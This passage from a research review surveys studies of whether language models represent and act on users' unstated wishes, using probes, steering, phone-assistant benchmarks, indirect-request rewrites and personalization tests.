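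Kwon, the independent researcher whose probe controls came up earlier, looked for this gap in a July 2026 study about users who share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Kwon found that small open models reliably represent which one the user wants, but some often offer feedback to people who only wanted recognition.

### Two wishes with the same ending

The study uses 60 objects, each of which appears in two messages. For a birdhouse, the openings are:

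- Recognition: "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one."
- Criticism: "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish."

Both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon trained the probe on the hidden state at the last position before the model's reply and tested it on openings that were not in the training data.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified the wish 100% of the time at layer 24, while the bag-of-words baseline scored 48%. Probes also reached 100% in Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored 99%, so models learn this distinction by predicting text, before assistant training.

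Only the opening that asks for criticism gives an instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the wish. Kwon therefore wrote a second set in which both users give an instruction, such as "please just celebrate this with me". On this set, the probes scored between 96% and 100% at the best of three layers in the four models tested. The bag-of-words baseline rose to 69%, since people use different words to ask for celebration and for criticism. Each set has at least one of these problems, but a probe that detected only instructions would have failed on the second set, and one that detected only particular words would have failed on the first.

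The perfect scores are for what Kwon calls stated intent, such as "Be blunt." The proud birdhouse maker only hints at what she wants. The results are therefore good evidence that the models represent what a user asks for, but weaker evidence that they infer what a user leaves unsaid.

### Wishes the user never mentions

Another set of messages comes closer to implicature. The user mentions only a circumstance, such as "it's a birthday present for my mom" or "it's going in my portfolio", and the reader has to infer that the first user wants appreciation and the second wants scrutiny. The probes identified the implied wish 87% to 95% of the time in the six models and 93% of the time in Qwen2.5-32B.

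The bag-of-words baseline scored 65% on these messages, so the words alone partly predict the answer. A sentence-embedding baseline might have scored higher, but Kwon did not run one on the messages.

Emotional tone is another possible shortcut, because a present for one's mother is a warmer subject than a portfolio. Kwon separated tone from intent by writing both warm and neutral messages for each wish. A probe trained only on warm messages cannot use warmth to tell the wishes apart, so it should fail on neutral ones unless it has learned something else. The probe scored 83% on the neutral messages in Qwen2.5-3B and 63% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50% for guessing.

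The Llama result is more troubling because probes trained and tested within one tone scored 100%. A probe that is perfect on warm messages but wrong on more than a third of neutral ones has mostly learned something specific to the warm ones. Yao and colleagues' rhetorical-question probes had a similar problem when transferred between Twitter and Reddit. Qwen's result supports the view that the model represents intent largely separately from tone, while Llama's supports it only weakly.

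A probe trained on the templates also correctly classified all 23 messages that Kwon wrote without a template, including "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone", so the probe works on more than one sentence pattern. But Kwon wrote both sets, and real users may hint at their wishes in ways Kwon did not think of.

### How the models replied

To measure behaviour, Kwon had each model reply to the 60 messages whose writers wanted recognition. Kwon counted a reply as successful if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback or help. One unsuccessful reply included the sentence "I'm here to help you with any feedback or guidance you need". Kwon then generated the replies again while steering the model towards recognition, using the weights of a logistic probe as the direction.

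| Model | Layer steered | Wish honoured by default | Wish honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 | 93% | 96% |

The first three models often failed to act on a wish that a probe could decode perfectly, and steering raised their scores by more than sampling error can explain. The other three usually acted on the wish already, so steering had little room to improve their scores.

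Kwon used a word list to identify replies that offered feedback, and it seems to have worked well. Kwon and two other people judged 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model, and the word list matched the majority judgment on 88% of them. By the majority's judgment, steering raised the share of replies offering feedback from 71% to 100%. For four of the models, Kwon chose the layer using the same messages that produced the scores, which can inflate the gain. In a separate run for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, Kwon chose the layer using half of the objects and tested it on the other half, and the gains were just as large.

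The first three models do use the intent to some extent. They gave feedback on 68% to 80% of messages when the user asked for criticism, but on at most 35% to 43% when the user wanted recognition. The effect was not strong enough to overcome their general tendency to offer help.

Kwon also stopped the replies after 40 tokens, or about 30 words, and a model that begins with congratulations may still go on to suggest improvements. When Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B towards recognition on a subset of 24 messages, feedback appeared in 3 of the replies at 45 tokens but in 17 at 100 tokens, so steering mostly delayed the feedback. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of steering lasted, and it was just as large when Kwon ignored the first sentence of each reply. The published 100-token runs cover only the three models with a clear gap, so the other models' scores of 82% to 93% might also fall in longer replies.

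Model size does not explain which models have the gap. Mistral-7B acted on the wish more often than Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen2.5-32B did so only 78% of the time. Before running the test, Kwon registered a prediction that in the three better models, the intent direction would align more closely with the words that open an acknowledgment. Two of them matched the prediction, but Phi-3.5-mini, which acted on the wish most often, had the weakest alignment of all six models. It remains unclear why some models act on the wish more often than others.

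### Why the intent is readable before steering works

Kwon also steered Qwen2.5-3B at different layers and compared the results with the probe's accuracy at each layer. The model has 36 layers. Without steering, it honoured the wish 65% of the time.

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Wish honoured when steered at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 60% |
| 24 | 100% | 67% |
| 28 | 99% | 100% |
| 33 | 98% | 88% |

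Kwon proposes that the model first represents what the user wants and only later uses that representation to compose the reply. A second measurement fits this account. Applying the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers shows which next words are already likely at each layer. Words that open an acknowledgment, such as "Congratulations", stayed improbable until layer 28 and then became much more likely.

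A model that uses the intent fully might also produce the results in the table. A probe succeeds if the information is present, but steering succeeds only if later layers respond to the change. At layer 24, the hidden states for these messages already indicate that the user wants recognition, so adding more of the same signal may be redundant. At layer 28, the model is selecting the first words of its reply, so steering there affects the reply more directly.

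Kwon concedes this. Probes often reach full accuracy before steering becomes effective, even for features that a model does act on, and Kwon had no such feature to compare with. Research on other features shows that the order of the layers means little. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe read the emotion best at layer 27, but steering worked best at layer 20, which is the reverse of Kwon's order. At layer 27, steering towards joy had no more effect than steering in a random direction. In another of the three models, the probe worked best at an earlier layer than steering did.

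The delay is also hard to see in Llama 3.1 8B. Its probe reached 99% at layer 10, and steering at that layer already raised the rate from 57% to 77%. Kwon treats this as no recovery because the two confidence intervals overlap, but they overlap only slightly, and a 20-point gain is hardly evidence that steering has no effect at that layer.

A direction that distinguishes two kinds of input in a model's hidden states may still fail to steer the model. Kwon first tried to steer Qwen2.5-3B at layer 24 with the difference of means between the two kinds of message. This did not work, and adding more of the direction tended to produce more unwanted feedback. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". In Gemma 2 2B, the difference of means separated invented places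 and things from real ones perfectly, but adding it to the hidden states made the model refuse less often and make up more facts.

### What the steering direction changes

Steering is Kwon's main evidence that the intent can affect the reply, but the direction used might represent something broader than the intent. Kwon compared the intent direction with 48 random directions of the same size. On 24 messages, Qwen2.5-3B gave feedback 17 times when steered towards criticism and 3 times when steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. In Qwen2.5-7B the difference was 16. The best random directions produced differences of 13 and 15, one message short in each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best random direction matched the intent direction in replies of this length, but the intent direction did better in longer ones.

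Steering also affected users who had asked for criticism. At the dose that produced the improvements, the share of these users who received any feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one of the two smaller Qwen models and from 80% to 12% in the other. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 68% to 42%. When steered, these Qwen models would usually have given only praise to the birdhouse maker who said "be blunt."

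Given these numbers, the direction may simply suppress feedback. Kwon argues against this by fitting a second direction to the replies, separating those with feedback from those without. Its similarity to the intent direction was only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical. That argument is weak because two directions can have a low similarity and still track the same thing. Galeone and colleagues built two directions that each separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, but the similarity between the two directions was 0.11.

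The loss of requested criticism is also consistent with Kwon's interpretation. If steering changed the represented intent from criticism to recognition, the model should withhold criticism, because it would treat the user as wanting praise. Asking the steered model what the user wanted could distinguish this from the possibility that the direction only suppresses feedback. The model should answer "recognition" if the direction carries the intent, but "criticism" if it only suppresses feedback.

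Two further contrasts had mixed results. In one, some users wanted to vent and others wanted a solution. Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish to vent 70% of the time without steering and 98% with it. Llama 3.1 8B honoured it 88% of the time without steering. Word counts alone identified 79% of these wishes, because users can hardly convey that they want to be heard without saying so.

The other contrast avoided that problem by leaving the wish unstated. The user described a difficulty, and the circumstances suggested whether they wanted support or help. Probes identified the wish 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for word counts. The models acted on it only slightly. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, offered solutions to 50% of users who wanted help and 32% of those who wanted support. Steering failed in both models tested, because random directions changed the replies more than the learned one did.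 Of the inferred wishes, this is the one that word counts reveal least. There is evidence that models represent it, but no evidence that changing the representation alters the reply.

### Telling the model what the user wants

A developer who wanted to close the gap would probably try a prompt before altering hidden states. Kwon compared the two approaches in Qwen2.5-3B.

| Condition | Wish for recognition honoured |
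|---|---|
| No prompt | 65% |
| Vague prompt | 45% |
| Explicit prompt | 93% |
| Steering without a prompt | 98% |
| Explicit prompt and steering | 100% |

The explicit prompt stated what the user wanted and worked about as well as steering. This shows that the model can reply without offering feedback, but not that it can use the intent it has inferred itself, because the prompt supplied the intent.

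The vague prompt is a better test of that, since it told the model to "consider what this person is looking for" and left the rest to the model. The rate fell by 20 points. Kwon's guess is that the model took the instruction as permission to help. The result comes from one wording and one small model, and the confidence intervals overlap, so vague prompts may not backfire in general. But it certainly gives no sign that a reminder is enough to make this model act on the wish it represents. (Whether an assistant should always grant such a wish is a separate question, and Kwon doesn't claim that withholding feedback is always right.)

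### Strategic games

One author produced all of this evidence and wrote all the messages, and the models were open ones released in 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters. Independent studies of other tasks can at least show whether models fail to use information that a probe can read.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on games with hidden information. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and each pair of choices earns a known number of points. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model must estimate from earlier rounds.

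Suppose the opponent chooses A 70% of the time. If the model chooses A, it earns 2 points when the opponent also chooses A and 9 when the opponent chooses B. If the model chooses B, it earns 6 points when the opponent chooses A and 4 when the opponent also chooses B. On average, A earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 points and B earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. A model with a good estimate of how often the opponent chooses A should therefore choose B.

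A linear probe decoded each model's estimate of its opponent from the hidden state just before the model chose. In about 95% of games, the best choice given that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random to optimal play, and acting on the decoded estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. This comparison has an advantage over Kwon's because the game defines the right choice and the result does not depend on steering.

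The two failures seem to have different causes, however. Kwon's explicit prompt nearly closed the gap, but when Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded estimate into the prompt, the models' choices changed a great deal without reliably earning more. So the models also had trouble turning an estimate into a good choice, even when the estimate was in plain text. Some of this trouble came from a preference for one letter. A model often gave "A" a probability above 90% when A was the best choice, but gave "B" a much lower probability when B was the best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter.

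Steering the model's hidden states towards a different estimate of the opponent had a modest effect in these games. It moved the model's play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the estimate has some influence on the choice.

Estimating the opponent's strategy requires little inference. A simple predictor that saw only the record of the game did almost as well as the probe, because the strategy is roughly the share of rounds in which the opponent chose A. Working out why someone mentions her mother's birthday requires more inference. The study is therefore evidence of a general gap between the information available to a model and how it acts, but it provides little evidence about users' intentions.

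The paper also contains the opposite case. In one version, the model had to infer the opponent's type from two possible tables of points. Probes read the type less accurately than in the simpler versions, yet Llama 3.1 70B made the best choice 94% of the time. Apparently a model can act well without a representation that the probe can find, perhaps because it reaches the answer in another way.

The gap is smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent model. Its hidden states are not public, so Sobotka and colleagues asked it for its estimate instead. Acting on that estimate would have improved its result in only 8.5% of games with two possible actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

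### Requests that need outside tools

Choo and colleagues predicted what a request to an assistant would require, and their results look similar at first. In four models, their probes got all three properties of a request right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 54% to 69% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right and the model's answer wrong on 29.6% of requests, and the reverse was true on 3.6%.

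But this gap is between what a probe can read from a model and how well the model labels a request when asked. The models never used a tool or carried out a request, so we don't know whether they would have acted correctly.

The size of the gap also varied by property. Llama's answers were only 1 point less accurate than the probe on whether a request would change something in the world, but 18 points less accurate on whether it needed outside information. The first property depends on a simple rule about verbs, while the second has a less obvious definition, because anything the model already knows counts as available information. This pattern fits the earlier suspicion that the probes did better partly because they had seen many more examples of unfamiliar categories, and the study does not support the gap that Kwon describes.

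*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is a better comparison because it recorded what models did. Four models were given arithmetic problems and access to a calculator. A problem counted as needing the calculator if the model had failed it at least once in ten attempts without one. By this standard, the models were wrong about whether to use the calculator on 26.5% to 54% of problems. Probes could often detect both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would use one, and most of the errors arose in the step from representing the need to making the decision.

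This is the same kind of gap as Kwon's, but the information concerns the model's own ability. Some of the errors are harmless. Most of Qwen3-8B's errors came from using the calculator on problems it could reliably solve without it, which many users would consider sensible.

### Cases where the output is the better guide

A model's own answers sometimes predict its behaviour better than probes of its hidden states do. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tried to predict which ingredients a model would avoid. The model's answers about what it would use predicted its later behaviour with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best probe and 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. The gap between probes and answers therefore depends on the task and the question.

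Whether a model acts on what it represents may also depend on whether it reasons first. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze to collect a key and reach a goal. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. They used the model's apparent preferences to estimate how much value it lost by not choosing the best move for the position it seemed to represent. The average loss was 0.467 when it had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes read its position less accurately after the reasoning, so a clearer representation cannot explain the improvement.

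The models in Kwon's study replied without reasoning first. It is hard to guess whether reasoning would have led them to let the birdhouse maker enjoy her success, because it might also have helped them think of improvements to suggest.

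## Testing whether assistants meet needs that users leave unsaid

Many assistants now send emails, change settings and delete files, so researchers can test them by checking what they did, without asking them what a remark means. These tests involve three kinds of unsaid need, and the assistant has to find each kind in a different place.

An indirect request can be found in the user's message itself. Someone who writes "I can't work out from this email when the audit starts" wants the date. An unstated requirement is a condition that the user expects an assistant to respect but does not state. It usually depends on the situation. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "Delete old documents to free up space". She presumably doesn't mean the only copy of a contract, so the assistant has to check which files have backups. A lasting preference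 may have come up in an earlier conversation. In an example from *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), a user comparing a salad with three foods made with yogurt or cheese remarks that "the salad fits my dietary needs, the others don't". An assistant that remembers this should not suggest ice cream a month later.

Only the indirect request is clearly a case of implied meaning, because the person asking about the audit wants the assistant to recognise her request. The person who needs space may never have thought about backups, in which case she implies nothing about them, even if she would be angry to lose the contract. A test of unstated requirements therefore also measures whether the assistant can predict what people usually want and whether it checks.

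### Hidden conditions on a simulated phone

In a February 2026 study, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave 16 models 205 requests to a phone assistant. Each model receives the request and a list of available actions, which the researchers based on Apple's Shortcuts app, but not the phone's current state, so it has to call an action to check, for example, whether a file has a backup. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone by following a written description of every setting and of what each action does. The tested model can take up to 50 steps. GPT-5.2 then compares the steps and the phone's final state with a list of conditions, typically three to five, and the tested model passes only if it meets all of them.

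| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 37.8% |

In one scenario, a user and her colleague want to listen to a podcast together, each wearing one of the colleague's AirPods. Stereo sends different sound to each ear, so the assistant should turn on Mono Audio, which plays everything in both earbuds. The phone's balance setting also favours the right side, so one of them would hear the podcast much more faintly unless the assistant centres it. The list has four conditions: the phone is connected to the colleague's AirPods, Mono Audio is on, the balance is near the centre, and the podcast is playing through those AirPods.

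GPT-5 met all four. It paired and connected the AirPods, read the audio settings, turned on Mono Audio and centred the balance. Turning on Mono Audio had paused the podcast, so GPT-5 also restarted it.

An assistant that only paired and connected the AirPods, as the words ask, would meet two of the conditions, because the podcast would keep playing. An assistant that also turned on Mono Audio, but didn't adjust the balance or notice that the podcast had stopped, would also meet two. The average share of conditions met therefore can't distinguish a literal assistant from one that worked out part of what the user needed.

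### Failing to infer and failing to look

In the same scenario, an assistant can miss an unstated requirement in two ways. A single action reports both the Mono Audio setting and the balance, and the assistant may never call it. Or it may call the action and see that the balance is off-centre, but change only Mono Audio because it fails to infer that the balance matters. In this kind of scenario, 11 models turned on Mono Audio 89% of the time and centred the balance only 11% of the time. These percentages don't show how many of the assistants had read the balance.

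A clearer case of failing to look is a scenario in which a user wants help with captions during a lecture. The sound was going to an Apple TV in the lecture room, which has its own caption settings, but most assistants turned on captions in the phone's settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked where the sound was going and turned on the right captions. Eight models skipped this check in 73% of the scenarios that involved sending sound to another device.

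Looking for a hidden fact also takes some inference, since an assistant has little reason to check where the sound is going unless it suspects that the answer matters. Researchers could distinguish failing to look for the fact from failing to use it by rerunning the failed scenarios with the fact written into the prompt. If a model then succeeds, it originally failed only because it didn't look for the fact.

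Some failures have a third cause, a lack of knowledge. In one scenario, a phone in Kenya uses Swahili, which the captions feature does not support, so the assistant should fall back on British English. Models missed this fallback in 88% of the scenarios that required it, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that these scenarios may test familiarity with Apple's software more than reasoning about the user.

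### What a pass rate of 48.3% means

The researchers selected the scenarios for difficulty, so the pass rate does not estimate how often assistants fail on everyday requests. One model drafted each scenario and kept adding complications until a second model failed it or the first ran out of tries. Human reviewers then removed unfair scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model met all the conditions and at least one other met no more than 70% of them. All 16 models came out in 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

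This selection also makes the ranking uncertain. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter take as a sign that newer versions don't automatically get better at this. But a version would score lower if the drafting process happened to target it more often. They checked that no single model dominated the selection, which reduces this risk. A higher reasoning setting changed the pass rates of six models by between −3.4 and +1.5 points, well within the margin of error.

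Some of the conditions are also debatable. The AirPods scenario requires the assistant to centre the balance but does not require it to restore the original setting afterwards. A user who hears poorly in one ear may have set the balance off-centre on purpose, and the assistant would have changed it permanently. In other scenarios, the researchers fault assistants for failing to restore a setting, such as when they turn off background sounds while the user reads and never turn them back on. Without pass rates for people given the same requests, it is hard to know what a sensible human assistant would score.

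### The same request in different words

Most of these requests are plain instructions, so they don't show whether indirect wording is itself an obstacle. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested this in October 2026 by rewriting requests to email assistants in different styles. They used three existing sets of tasks:

- EnronQA: 400 questions about people's email archives. A search program finds five emails, and the model answers from them.
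- ToolTalk: 50 conversations in which an agent has to call the right tools, out of 28 available.
- WorkBench: 90 email tasks in a simulated office. The agent succeeds only if it leaves the office's records in exactly the right state.

GPT-5.4 mini rewrote each request in ten styles. An indirect version, like the message about the audit, hints at the request, states a need or expresses uncertainty. An automatic check rejected versions that left out a number, and GPT-5.4 rejected those that changed the request or did not fit the intended style.

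Indirect wording lowered all three models' scores on both EnronQA and ToolTalk. The drop was statistically significant in five of the six cases.

| System and model | Score with original wording | Change with indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| EnronQA, GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.8% | −3.2 points |
| EnronQA, GPT-5.4 mini | 91.2% | −3.2 points |
| EnronQA, Kimi K2.6 | 90.2% | −1.5 points (not significant) |
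| ToolTalk, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.7% | −22.4 points |
| ToolTalk, GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | −19.7 points |
| ToolTalk, Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | −14.3 points |

GPT-5.6 Terra, the only model tested on WorkBench, scored 10.7 points lower when the wording was indirect. These models are about two years newer than those that confused indirect requests with plain statements in Koo and colleagues' Korean test, so the difficulty has persisted through several generations of models.

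The drops on ToolTalk look large partly because of the scoring. A conversation has about four user turns on average and fails if the agent misses a single required action in any of them. The share of required actions that GPT-5.6 Terra completed fell by 11 points, about half as much as its success rate. Its rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly, so the added failures were mostly missed actions, which a user might not notice if the reply sounded fine.

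The drops on EnronQA may be smaller because the model's instructions there are to answer the question in one sentence, which already indicates that the user is asking something. A ToolTalk agent has to decide whether a remark calls for any action at all. However, the two scores measure different things, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable.

### Does explicitness explain the drop?

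Chen and colleagues think that performance depends on how explicitly a request states what to do. Requests rewritten in a direct style scored about the same as the originals, so rewriting alone is not the problem. The researchers also used a grammar-analysing program to measure how often the original request's main verb, such as "send", remained the main verb after rewriting. The table compares these rates with the changes in GPT-5.6 Terra's scores.

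| Style | Verb kept, ToolTalk | Change in score, ToolTalk | Verb kept, WorkBench | Change in score, WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 65% | −2.0 | 31% | −2.6 |
| Concise | 62% | −9.0 | 28% | +4.1 |
| Casual | 55% | −4.0 | 19% | −0.4 |
| Verbose | 36% | −4.7 | 14% | −1.9 |
| Formal | 27% | −13.9 | 16% | −12.2 |
| Indirect | 5% | −22.4 | 5% | −10.7 |

The formal and indirect styles generally moved the verb out of its main position and caused the largest drops. The formal result fits the explanation because the instructions for formal rewriting recommended openings such as "Would you be able to let me know", which is an indirect request. With formal wording, the agent called no tool in 12.2% of WorkBench tasks, up from 0.4%.

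But the position of the verb can't fully explain the lost points. On WorkBench, verbose requests kept the verb in that position slightly less often than formal ones, yet lost only 1.9 points. A verbose message surrounds the request with chatter but may still state it outright, so explicitness may matter in a way that the grammatical measure misses.

Unfamiliar wording is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues also used a rule-based program to rewrite the requests in the grammar of several varieties of English. The Indian English version lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's ToolTalk score by 14.7 points, although the rules don't change how direct a request is. The program applied every feature it could, so its sentences were probably odder than anything an Indian user would type. A language model wrote the indirect requests, and their wording may also have been odd.

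On EnronQA, part of the drop comes from the search program. With indirect wording, its five results included the right email 1.8 points less often, which could account for about half of GPT-5.6 Terra's 3.2-point loss.

Some rewrites may also have lost information. On WorkBench, rewrites that hid the action often also dropped the name of the record to change, and only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed the checks. The published comparison still lists all 90 tasks, so the WorkBench figure for indirect wording is the least certain of the three.

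Finally, an agent that does nothing may be unsure what the user meant rather than unaware that the user implied anything, and the scoring gives no credit for asking. A good follow-up would be to ask the agent, after each failure, what the user wanted. If it answers correctly, it represents the user's wish but fails to act on it, as Kwon found in small models.

### Telling the model what the user implies

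If a user only hints at a request, a developer can try telling the model what kind of request to expect. *Implicature in Interaction* tested whether people prefer the resulting replies. The researchers wrote 30 messages for the study, ten for each of three classes of hint: information, guidance and feeling. For example, a user who writes "I don't know how to start this assignment" is seeking guidance.

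In the first experiment, 51 people sorted the messages into the three classes. Two people chose the same class for a message 61% of the time on average, so the purpose was often debatable. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human choice on 26 of the 30 messages. GPT-3.5 agreed on 10, as many as expected from guessing.

In the second experiment, five models replied to each message twice, once with a short definition of the message's class in the prompt and once without. Each of 84 people rated 20 replies from 1 to 5. Replies written with the definition scored significantly higher on relevance and quality, but the gains were modest. Relevance rose by 0.21 to 0.36 points depending on the class, and quality by 0.07 to 0.40, with the smallest gains for messages that sought information.

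In the third experiment, 29 new people compared ten pairs of replies side by side and preferred the reply written with the definition 67.6% of the time. The researchers had picked these pairs at random from those whose ratings differed by more than two points, so the figure is weak evidence about typical replies. The statistical test also treated the 290 choices as independent, although they concern only ten pairs.

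The main limitation is that the prompt named the right class, so the researchers had already done the inferring and the model only had to write a suitable reply. Kwon's explicit prompt had the same limitation. A fairer test would have the model classify the message itself and then reply accordingly. GPT-4o might do well, but GPT-3.5 would often give itself the wrong class. A third set of replies, written with the definition of a wrong class, would show whether the gain comes from the right class or just from a longer and more specific prompt.

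### Estimating the gap between question and need

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of this work to the model. In the paper's example, a user asks "where is Lin Wei?" but wants to know whether she is free to talk. Before looking anything up, AURA has a language model list the needs that might lie behind the question and estimate the gap between them and the literal question. A gap of 0 means the literal answer is enough, and a gap of 1 means the user wants something else entirely.

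The gap limits how many facts the assistant may look up. The limit is zero when the gap is below 0.2 and rises in steps after that. For Lin Wei, the model estimates a gap of 0.6, which allows three lookups. The assistant stops after two, when it has learned that she is busy and can tell the user.

The test takes place in a simulated town with five characters. Anyone can see where a character is and what she is doing, but the assistant has to look up her mood, her plans and whether she is free. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to 100 questions across four scenes, scoring each from 0 to 1 for how well it covered the hidden need. AURA averaged 0.80, an ordinary agent that could make up to three lookups averaged 0.73, and a model that saw only the public facts averaged 0.22. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to look things up, and the estimated gap added 0.07.

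The estimate did not work as intended either. AURA helped less on questions with a larger estimated gap, where it should have helped more. Its largest gain, 0.29, was on questions about where someone was, because an ordinary agent had little reason to look further. It did worse than the ordinary agent on questions that hid a longer-term goal. AURA also recommends particular lookups, and a simpler version without these recommendations scored higher, at 0.83. Li and colleagues conclude that the estimate is useful for deciding whether to look further, but not for judging how much looking will help.

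The score for covering the need rewards an assistant for volunteering extra facts but does not penalize it for doing so when the user only wanted to know where Lin Wei was, because the researchers chose an unstated need for each of the 100 questions. People who compared AURA's answers with the ordinary agent's, with the true facts in front of them, rated AURA's significantly lower on factual accuracy and not significantly better on three other measures. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long and contained more claims that the lookups did not support.

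### Preferences that users never state

Remembering a preference is harder when the user only hinted at it. Many assistants search old conversations for words or topics that resemble the new request, so a remark about "dietary needs" may not match a request for a dessert. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* reports that, in the salad example, text-search methods chose correctly when the user had said she was lactose intolerant but picked a dairy dessert when she had only hinted at it.

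In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users and expressed each preference in four ways: as a plain statement, as an explicit mention during a longer chat, through a device such as a metaphor or a rhetorical question, and through experiences the user describes over several conversations. The model later had to answer a request to which the preference applied.

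GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini followed preferences less well as the wording became less explicit. The wording affected the other five models less, probably because they often ignored even plainly stated preferences. A preference spread over several conversations is harder to follow because the model has to combine clues as well as interpret them. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as worked examples did, so part of the problem was that they didn't use the information they had unless reminded.

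In the multiple-choice questions about things a user disliked, the right option was again the odd one out. When the same models judged one option at a time, they scored closer to chance.

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test in which users almost never state their preferences. A user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to reveal what she likes to eat. Much later she asks for something else, and the model has to choose among four reasonable replies, only one of which suits her. GPT-5 wrote the conversations for 1,000 invented users, and the researchers discarded questions that a model could answer without seeing the conversation.

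The paper's abstract gives scores of 37% to 48% for OpenAI's 2025 models, though its results section gives up to 55% for the GPT-5 models. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Removing irrelevant conversations, which shortened the text from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, did not significantly help, so the models probably struggled mainly to interpret the clues, not to find them. Some clues may also be too faint for anyone to interpret, and only a human score on the same questions could rule that out.

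After training on 18,000 similar questions, Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, overtook the large models, scoring 54% compared with 46% for GPT-5 Chat. But GPT-5 had generated both the training and test questions, so the small model may partly have learned how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference.

For questions that ask for a written reply, the researchers had GPT-5 Chat judge whether the reply suited the user. *APM* (2026) found that language models acting as judges reward generally well-written replies whether or not they fit the person, which is a reason to be wary of such scores. In this case, the written and multiple-choice results largely agreed.

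The models again relied on prior beliefs, in this case stereotypes about people with the user's background. They got 49% of questions right when the preference matched the stereotype, 42% when it was neutral and 33% when it went against the stereotype. Discarding questions that a model could answer without the conversation did not prevent this, because the conversation also reveals the user's background.

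Models scored lowest on messages that mention somebody else's preference. For example, a user might ask for a translation of a friend's email that mentions the friend's love of sushi, which isn't evidence of the user's own tastes. Models got only 17.5% of these questions right, with a wide margin of error, compared with 42% when the preference was the user's own. Random guessing on these four-way questions would score 25%, so the lower score suggests that the models were drawn to the other person's preference and mistook it for the user's.

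## Choosing between the literal request, the inferred wish and a question

An assistant can fail a user by missing what she meant. Even the best model on the simulated phone met every unstated condition in fewer than half of the scenarios. An assistant can also act on a wish the user doesn't have, as when a model takes a friend's love of sushi for the user's own. An assistant that responds to fainter hints will usually miss fewer wishes but infer more that the user doesn't have. A test that counts only missed wishes therefore rewards an assistant for inferring too many.

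### Missed requests and imagined ones

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni Demand Understanding*, measured both errors in models that process sound, or sound and video. Their September 2026 benchmark has 2,078 scenes, of which 1,801 are synthetic and 277 are recordings of actors. In some scenes, a user wants something from the assistant. In others, someone says something that sounds like a request but isn't addressed to the assistant, such as a line from a film playing in the room or a question to another person.

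The model has to report whether the user wants anything from it and, if so, what she wants and which parts of the context show this. The researchers split the correct answer into key points, and a judge model counts how many of them the tested model's answer covers. The table gives results for the sound-only scenes.

| Model | Key points covered when there was a request | Scenes without a request in which the model found one |
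|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 31.7% |
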